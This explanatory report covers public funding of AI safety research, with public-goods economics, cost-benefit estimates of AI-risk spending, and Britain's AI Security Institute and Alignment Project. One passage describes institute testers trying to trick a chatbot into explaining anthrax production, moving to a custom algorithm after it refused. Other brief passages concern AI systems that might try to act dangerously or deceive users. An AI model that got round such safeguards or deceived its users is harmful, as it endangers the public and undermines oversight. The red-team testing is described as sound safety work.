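# Public funding of AI safety research and international regulation of AI: options and trade-offs

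## Why AI safety research is underfunded, and what governments can do about it

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend, how to measure the dangers of those systems and how to limit the harm they can do. That harm ranges from fraud and faulty advice to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do part of the research, and universities, charities and government institutes do the rest. A government that wants more safety can pay for research or regulate the developers. Either way, much of the benefit goes to people in other countries, whose governments may have contributed nothing, so each government has a reason to wait for others to act. The economic theory of public goods, which predates AI,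 describes this situation.

### Public goods, externalities and free riding

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. A grain of rice, by contrast, is a private good. Scientific ideas are mostly public goods. The idea of a steam engine is one, for example, though any particular steam engine is not. A published method for testing whether an AI model behaves dangerously is similar to the idea, since a laboratory in Seoul can use it without leaving less for one in Toronto. Economists would class the method as a global public good because its benefits cross borders and reach most countries.

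An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, such as smoke from a factory or the pollination of an orchard by a neighbour's bees. AI safety involves both kinds. A developer that releases an unsafe model bears only part of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that creates non-consensual intimate images, where much of the harm falls on the victims, and argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that finds a way to make models safer also collects only part of the gain, because its rivals can copy the method. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on using insurance to regulate frontier AI, adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront fixed costs. It expresses a strong suspicion that too little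 of this research takes place, and calls public grants essential.

Companies do spend some money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, whose position is like that of a frontier developer, may spend too little because it isn't paid for the full benefit of its safety work. This result is theoretical and concerns toxicity, misuse and misinformation. Underspending is probably worse for catastrophic risks, since most of the victims would not be customers of any of these companies.

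Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways of contributing: giving up resources, as taxpayers do for an army, and holding back from something harmful, as a factory does when it limits its smoke. AI policy needs both money for research and restraint in development. Within a country, the state can compel either through taxes and penalties. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), argues that because there is no world government, the supply of international public goods depends on what states voluntarily agree to do.

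Economists have used laboratory experiments to test how much people contribute to a shared good when nothing compels them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical game in which ten students receive €10 each and decide in secret how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone gives everything, each student leaves with €20, but a lone holdout would leave with €28, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. In practice, total contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the best possible amount. They fall as the game goes on and rise when the players can talk face to face. Governments may behave differently from students, but the experiments suggest that free riding more often reduces contributions than eliminates them.

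### How much of a public good is enough

A shortfall implies a right amount to fall short of. Samuelson, in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), gave a mathematical form to a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had developed over the preceding 75 years. With an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer compares the price of another loaf with what that loaf is worth to him alone. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so the values add up. Society should keep supplying the good until

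MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB (marginal benefit) is what one more unit is worth to one person or country, and MC (marginal cost) is what that unit costs.

Suppose ten identical countries can all use the same research, and the next dollar of spending is worth 2 − 0.1G dollars to each of them, where G is the total spent so far in billions. A country that considers only its own benefit stops at $10 billion, when another dollar is worth just one dollar to it, though that dollar would still be worth ten dollars to the ten countries together. Under Samuelson's rule, spending would continue until the next dollar is worth one dollar to all ten combined, which happens at $19 billion. But once any country has spent the first $10 billion, none of the ten gains by adding more on its own.

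The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe how much a country benefits from research, and a country that expects to pay in proportion to the benefit it declares has an incentive to understate it. Finding how much is worth spending on AI safety therefore takes a separate calculation.

Some projects also come whole or not at all. Take a research programme that costs $10 billion and is worth $3 billion to each of ten countries. It is worth $30 billion in all, three times its cost, and still no country will pay for it alone, since the payer would lose $7 billion. The outcome depends on how many countries share the bill:

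| Countries that pay | Each payer's share ($ billion) | Each payer's net gain ($ billion) | Gain of each country that does not pay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | −7.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.89 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | none |

If all ten countries pay, each gains a net $2 billion. A country that drops out gains $3 billion instead, and the other nine will continue because they still gain. They could threaten to cancel the programme, but the threat is not credible until only four payers are left, when one more departure would end the programme. Barrett argues that a threat against free riders must be severe and credible, and that it becomes less credible as the number of countries grows. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the other parties went ahead without it. Barrett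 still thinks that countries will probably supply all-or-nothing goods like this one if they can coordinate their contributions. One example is CERN, the European physics laboratory that a group of states founded by treaty in 1953.

If the programme is instead worth $12 billion to one of the ten countries and $3 billion to each of the others, the first country will pay the whole $10 billion cost and still gain $2 billion. The other nine will free ride, receiving $27 billion of benefit without paying, but the research will get done without a treaty. Barrett's real example is the polio vaccine, which Americans paid to develop for their own benefit and the whole world uses.

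It would be a mistake to rely on voluntary contributions to fund AI safety research. Smallpox eradication cost about $100 million in outside assistance over roughly ten years and brought the world about $1.35 billion a year in benefits. The United States alone gained $150 million a year, more than the total outside assistance. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, and the campaign came close to failing. Barrett attributes this less to free riding than to governments not understanding what they stood to gain. That is a discouraging precedent for AI safety, where the gains are far harder to estimate.

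### Sum, best shot and weakest link

So far, this section has counted every dollar equally, whoever spent it. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that efforts can combine in other ways. Some goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. For example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions by a tonne helps equally in any country. A best-shot good depends only on the largest single effort, as when one laboratory discovers how to make a vaccine. A weakest-link good depends only on the smallest effort, as with eradicating a disease, which fails if the disease survives in even one country.

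Hirshleifer showed that voluntary supply falls further short for best-shot goods than for goods whose supply is the sum of all contributions, and less far short for weakest-link goods. If one laboratory has already reached level 8 on a best-shot good, another's effort at level 5 adds nothing, so each laboratory would rather leave the effort to others. On a weakest-link good, a country at level 5 limits everyone to 5 even if the others are at level 8, so moving up to 6 raises its own protection as well as theirs. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three cases experimentally and found the predicted pattern.

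A published safety method is close to a best-shot good. Once one team finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it. The obstacle is funding. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of a later book by Barrett, notes that leaders would rather leave even these goods to other countries with the means to fund them. But a single willing government, or a small group, is enough. Safety research doesn't fit the category perfectly, because it also advances in small steps by many researchers, and when nobody knows which approach will work, several attempts are worth funding.

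Restraint in dangerous development is close to a weakest-link good. If five of the six countries able to build a dangerous system hold back and the sixth builds it, all six face the danger. The other five cannot supply the missing restraint, though they may be able to pay or press the sixth to change course. The fit is again imperfect, because countries that cannot train such systems matter little, just as Monaco matters little to the climate in Anomaly's example, and because restraint by some countries may still delay a dangerous system or reduce the number of attempts to build one.

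Hirshleifer's finding that weakest-link goods suffer less from free riding offers little reassurance about AI. It assumes that a country that relaxes its efforts gets only a lower level of protection, whereas a country that keeps developing AI while others hold back may gain markets and military power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, notes that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages. Races between developers strengthen the temptation to keep developing AI. Leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to a place with weaker rules, also strengthens it, because a strict country may lose the industry and still face the danger.

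Funding and regulation therefore face different obstacles, and success with one does not bring success with the other. One country's researchers could produce the polio vaccine, but eradicating polio requires every country to use it. Similarly, a government can fund a safety method and publish it, but a developer in another country can decline to adopt it because it is slow or costly.

### Where the label fits AI safety badly

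*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from universities and policy groups in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, is the most detailed attempt to apply this theory to AI. It claims that much of the knowledge from safety research is non-rival and hard to confine, so companies and states will supply too little of it. It concludes that this justifies both public investment and international coordination, but recommends no particular policy. The paper uses the same three categories: common safety standards need effort from many parties, basic monitoring must exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, and breakthroughs in robustness or formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) suit a concentrated effort. It also notes that great powers may form a "privileged group", able and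 willing to supply safety for their own benefit whatever others do, like the country with $12 billion at stake.

Much of the paper concerns the limits of the label. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safe and controllable AI, which would benefit everyone, from the resources and knowledge needed to produce it. Researchers, money and computing power are scarce, and whoever has them can keep them from others. Patents and trade secrets restrict access to some findings, and states may keep safety tools secret to preserve a technological lead. Blomquist and colleagues expect most such knowledge to spread eventually, partly because researchers in the field tend to publish openly. That seems least likely for the work that matters most to a rival.

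Some safety work also improves a company's product, which gives the company a commercial reason to do it and a reason not to share it. According to Blomquist and colleagues, testing protocols, incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output can be separated from progress in AI capabilities. Reliability research, alignment research (work on making a model's aims match its makers' intentions) and methods for supervising very capable systems are much harder to separate. Sharing such research may help a competitor build a stronger model, a problem known as capability spillover.

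Some methods also only work on one company's models. A monitoring tool may depend on the internal workings of a system that outsiders cannot inspect, so publishing a description of it does little for anyone else. Economists use the term "club good" for a good that many people could use at once but whose owner can shut people out. According to the encyclopedia entry on public goods, the boundary between club goods and public goods shifts with technology and law. A developer that gives outside researchers access to its models turns part of a club good into a public one, and a government could make that access a condition of funding.

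Blomquist and colleagues also object on political grounds that if safety belongs to everyone, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may feel less responsible for it. Companies might also cut their own research if they expect to have to give away the results. Public funding could have a similar effect by replacing private funding, though evidence from other fields suggests the effect is mild. Studies of American public radio cited in the encyclopedia found that each dollar from the government reduced private giving by 12 to 19 cents. An AI developer with shareholders might cut its spending more than radio donors did.

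The label fits best, then, where research is published, works on many developers' models and adds little to their power. Much of the field does not meet that description by default, and a government that wants a public good for its money has to insist on it. Its main instruments are these:

- Grants: the government pays outside researchers and can require them to publish.
- State institutes: the government employs its own researchers and testers.
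- Prizes: the government pays only for results, so researchers carry the cost of failure.
- Levies: an industry pays a compulsory charge, and the law reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose such as safety research.
- Duties on developers: the law obliges companies to do safety work at their own expense.
- Licences and audits: companies need permission for certain activities, and outsiders check their conduct.
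- Treaties: countries promise money or restraint on condition that others do the same.

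## How much to spend: Charles Jones's calculation

The theory of public goods explains why countries spend too little on AI safety research, but not how much would be enough. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to calculate that amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the value that US government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next twenty years, spreading the payment over those years comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

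This sum leaves out future generations and any concern for other people. It assumes only that Americans want to stay alive. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and nobody knows how to do that. The right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove, and that estimate is the weakest part of the calculation.

### The price of a small risk

Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. They derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers can find such amounts by asking people directly or by looking at what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra employers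 pay for dangerous work. US agencies mainly use wages. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Extinction is very different from the risks of a dangerous job. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply published with Jones's chapter by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones has to treat the loss of everyone as the sum of individual losses. The public may value avoiding extinction at more or less than that sum.

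Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. In response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, people stayed at home and businesses closed, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected others, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects foreigners as much as its own people.

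The comparison does show that a country can "spend" on safety by giving up output. A country that slows AI development by law does this even if its government pays nothing, so the calculation is relevant to regulation as well as research grants.

### The model

In Jones's model, one person stands for the whole population. This person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of some years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the danger is over. The best choice is the one that makes this sum as large as possible:

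u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety lowers the first part of the sum and raises the second. The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. This is Samuelson's comparison of marginal benefit with marginal cost, except that it includes only one country's benefit.

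Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to use:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess. The risk is 1%. The value of life is 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%.

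For more detailed results, the model needs a curve that relates total spending to risk. Jones assumes that part of the risk will remain whatever anyone spends, and that the rest shrinks by a constant proportion for each year's worth of GDP. Written in years of GDP, the curve is

δ = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^G

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, ξ is the proportion of that removable risk which one full year's GDP would eliminate, and G is total spending in years of GDP. In the baseline case δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. As Jones put it in slides from August 2025, spending an entire year's GDP would then reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

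### The results

The baseline period is ten years. By the end of it, a 40-year-old who had 40 years to live has 30 left, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting at 1% a year, that is about 122 times a year's consumption. The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing. With these numbers, the condition for the best level of spending becomes

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

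The 6.93 is ten years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, because spending one year's GDP halves the removable risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5% × 122. The squared term reflects an assumption that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. When s is 15.8%, both sides are about 3.0, so the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk every year for ten years. That spending would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

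Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
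| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of it from 0% to 100%, the proportion of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

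The best amount to spend was zero in a third of the main simulations. That happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth the lost consumption, either because the risk is very small or because spending does little to reduce it. Optimal spending falls from its baseline level to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

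### A mismatch of units

The model's results are much too high for its assumptions. In the baseline, Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that value, and eliminates only two thirds of the removable risk.

The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period. The equation compares the two without converting them to the same unit, so each life counts ten times too much. With both in years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount is zero. Most of the simulations would also give zero. The 1.8% from the shorter formula would become 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

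The opening arithmetic doesn't have this problem. Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher than 1% or if money is more effective than Jones assumes. With an initial risk of 5%, the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers, the corrected equation gives about 8% of GDP a year.

In the August 2025 slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. Spending that much every year for ten years would be worth the money to the United States, counting only American lives, if it lowered a 1% extinction risk to about 0.96%. On the baseline curve, the same money would lower the risk only to 0.99%. The case for $100 billion a year depends on this difference of 0.03 percentage points, and no one has measured how safety spending affects extinction risk.

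Small budgets may achieve more than the baseline curve implies. Jones calibrates the curve by imagining that a country devotes its whole output to safety for a year, which makes the first billion dollars hardly more useful than the thousandth. Real funders choose the most promising projects first, and a field that has received little money should have some good ones left. However, research might fail to solve the problem at any price. Jones uses simulations to account for this uncertainty, but their range for effectiveness is a guess, so averaging over millions of them adds no evidence. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is". He added that it was far more than anyone was spending.

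### A cheaper programme and a lower bar

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one particular list of measures is worth its price to Americans, again without counting future generations, rather than looking for an ideal budget. The measures are meant to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI from causing a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over a decade. That gives an American about a 1% risk of dying in one during the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

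The list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of that would pay for defences against pandemics, including a system that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point, and then calculate the benefit in steps:

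- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

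The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost under cautious assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. If the package cut the risk by half a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost, using the standard value of life and a discount rate of 3%.

The tenth of a percentage point is a judgement, so this estimate has the same weakness as Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by imagining a large set of worlds that match what is known about ours, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would reduce AI risk by less than a twentieth as much. But Shulman and Thornley's package is mostly about pandemics, where better masks and vaccines have a known use.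 The AI portion needs only a very small effect to be worthwhile. By the same valuation, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley belong to the longtermist tradition, which gives great weight to the long-run future, but they argue that a democratic government should do no more to reduce existential risk than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in that risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would reject such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to impose the policy on them anyway. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens are willing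 to pay, so it rarely justifies spending much more than they would choose to give.

They also expect to lose little by stopping there, because the measures that most reduce existential risk are mostly cheap enough to pass the test. Later measures add less because they overlap with earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that, once spreading, it destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point. The argument seems more convincing for pandemics than for AI, where nobody yet knows whether the cheap measures work.

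Governments may go further when citizens want them to. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each to help future generations, Shulman and Thornley think the government should spend that $1.65 billion on things like refuges. The case in which Jones counts future people could meet the same standard if voters value those people as the model assumes.

### Other countries, and asteroids

A calculation for the United States leaves out the benefits to everyone else, which brings back the free-rider problem. The value of a statistical life roughly follows income (Chevalier notes that both are about half as high in Europe), and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. On that basis, a dollar that buys Americans 42 cents' worth of safety in the corrected baseline would be worth about $1.70 to the world. Countries together would then gain from safety spending that would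 be a bad investment for any one of them alone.

Shulman and Thornley give a similar example. A programme that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be too expensive for the United States alone, which would gain $646 billion, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Jones doesn't specify who should pay. In the interview with Gilson, he describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because holding back would not stop the others. He mentions a tax on AI chips to fund research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, but doesn't develop either idea.

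Chevalier takes asteroid defence as evidence of what governments actually pay to prevent extinction. Like AI, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one also protects other countries. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier roughly estimates that the American programme has halved the annual chance of an asteroid devastating the United States, from 2.4 to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million. The programme cost about $3 billion on a generous count, or about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

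The assumption that the programme halved the risk is a guess. If it had removed only a tenth of the risk, the implied value of a life would be about $3.7 million, still only half of Jones's figure. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. A lack of public support doesn't explain the low spending, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority.

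Underspending on asteroids shows that a favourable calculation won't secure funding by itself, though it doesn't show that $7.5 million is the wrong value, since governments can make mistakes. Chevalier expects funding to be harder to secure for AI risk, because the public can't check whether the government is spending enough against a risk that experts dispute. Other countries might also go beyond free riding and speed up their own AI development while the United States held its developers back. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

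Even at the asteroid price of $0.75 million per life, spending about 0.4% of US GDP a year on AI safety, or more than $100 billion, would be justified if it removed a 1% risk over twenty years.

### What the world spends now

No official body adds up spending on AI safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online page of rough estimates, is one of the few attempts to cover every kind of funder. Its figures for 2025 are worldwide:

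| Who spends | Amount in 2025 ($ million) | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, internally | 400–700 | Study of models' inner workings, training with human feedback, testing for dangers |
| Foundations and donors | 150–250 | Academic research, training of researchers, policy work |
| Governments | 100–200 | Technical standards, testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, military work |
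| Universities | 50–100 | Research on aims, reliability and fairness |
| Total | 700–1,250 | |

The company figure is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Training with human feedback makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, so companies would do much of it even if it didn't improve safety. Olson (2026) counted people instead of money in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and concluded that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is also a rough estimate, which depends on which jobs count as safety work. The government figure is small. Britain's Alignment Project, a grant fund open to researchers in other countries, began in 2025 with about £15 million.

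The estimate for foundations is almost certainly too low. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, made about $400 million in public grants in 2025 for AI safety and closely related work. Judging from public grant lists and announcements, all the main donors together gave about $550 million that year and plan to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because donors give through one another. They also include work only loosely related to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for about $250 million of the 2026 plans, but that budget also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the foundation has no way for outside researchers to apply for AI safety funding.

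Adding the 2026 plans to the 2025 figures for companies and governments gives between $2 billion and $3 billion a year. That is less than 0.01% of US GDP and perhaps a fortieth of the $100 billion that Jones finds easy to justify, but more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. By their standard, the world may already be spending enough to pay for the AI measures on their list, although most of the money comes from companies and donors and very little from governments.

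Donors could soon give much more. The head of Coefficient Giving expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That forecast covers giving to all causes, and in September 2026 it still depended on Anthropic and OpenAI completing planned stock-market listings. Stan cautions that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. A fall in their share prices could cut the budgets of the people who check their models, and some donors would lose money if the checks led to stricter rules. Governments can pay for research without that conflict, though they would have to find enough qualified people to do it. *Safety Spending at Scale* warns that money alone is not enough, but suggests that money combined with a deliberate effort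 to bring in new researchers could transform the field within three to five years.

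## Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project

Britain uses two of the instruments listed earlier, a state institute and research grants. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable AI models and studies how to make them safer. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that pools money from governments, companies and foundations to support researchers in several countries. Most of the companies whose models the institute tests are headquartered abroad, and most other governments spend little on AI safety. Britain's experience therefore gives some idea of what one country can do without waiting for others.

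### The institute

The government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm.

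A test like this can show whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether its safeguards keep that knowledge from users. The AI Security Institute said in an August 2026 job notice that its chemical and biological team studies both questions. The team includes virologists, bacteriologists and software engineers, and gives its findings to governments and AI developers.

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release, even if it finds a serious danger. Developers give it access voluntarily. They have some reason to, since they get expert testing and the goodwill of a government that might otherwise legislate. But a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating, and one that never agreed to testing faces no penalty.

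The institute's budget has grown since 2023, when the taskforce that became the institute received £100 million. In October 2026, ahead of the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. Over three years, it would come to £40 million (about $54 million) a year, a large addition to the $100 million to $200 million that all governments together spent on AI safety in 2025.

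The institute gives part of its money to outside researchers. One programme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how AI could disrupt systems such as financial markets, hospitals and transport, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Another, the Challenge Fund, offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad. The institute asks applicants for research that would not happen without the grant, which is a sensible guard against merely replacing private funding.

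The October 2026 package also includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will mainly use AI to defend against disease, whereas the institute looks for dangers in AI itself. The lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit organisation. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. At face value, the two companies will supply up to two thirds of the lab's resources. However, the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on those companies' products.

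### How the Alignment Project works

The Alignment Project funds work on two problems described in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and the second is how to build systems that do not try. It would be unwise to rely on only one of these approaches.

The British members of the coalition behind the fund are the institute, the research funder UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for ambitious and risky projects. Canadian and Australian public bodies are also members. The corporate members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the rest are foundations and investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

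Successful applicants can receive several kinds of support, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*:

- Grants: usually £50,000 to £1 million for each project.
- Compute: time on Amazon's cloud computers, for experiments that most universities could not afford.
- Venture capital: investment by private funders in companies that want to sell safety tools.
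- Advice: help from specialists, including the institute's own researchers.

The venture capital does not fit well with the idea of a public good, since a safety tool for sale is a club good at best. The investment may still be worthwhile if the tool works and developers buy it. Grant applicants must explain how they will disseminate their findings, share them with interested parties or apply them in practice, which is a looser condition than a duty to publish.

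The institute chooses projects in stages:

1. Applicants send a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget.
2. The institute checks that they are eligible and judges the proposal on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team.
3. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", whom the institute assigns to them.
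4. A panel that is independent of the sponsors assesses the full applications. Each funder in the coalition may also score them by its own criteria.
5. Winners sign a funding agreement and receive their money monthly in arrears, as long as they report on their progress.

In the first round, the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week for the second stage, between the deadline for expressions of interest and the first decisions. Starting with an expression of interest makes it easier for outsiders to apply, since they do not have to write a long proposal that will probably fail, but it makes the first decisions depend heavily on a brief first impression.

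### The first round

The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute shortlisted 101 of them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants. By then new members had brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. About 7% of applications succeeded, and the £27 million averages £450,000 a project. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

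One of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. The system tracks the source of its information and how trustworthy that source is, so that it can separate facts from opinions. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. LawZero trains the checking component to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives its users.

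The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lead a project on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to behave as the designer wants. A well-designed auction, for example, can give bidders a reason to reveal what an object is worth to them. Bergemann, Morris and colleagues want to find similar rules for AI systems. They are also studying what a system should remember, because a designer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do with a person.

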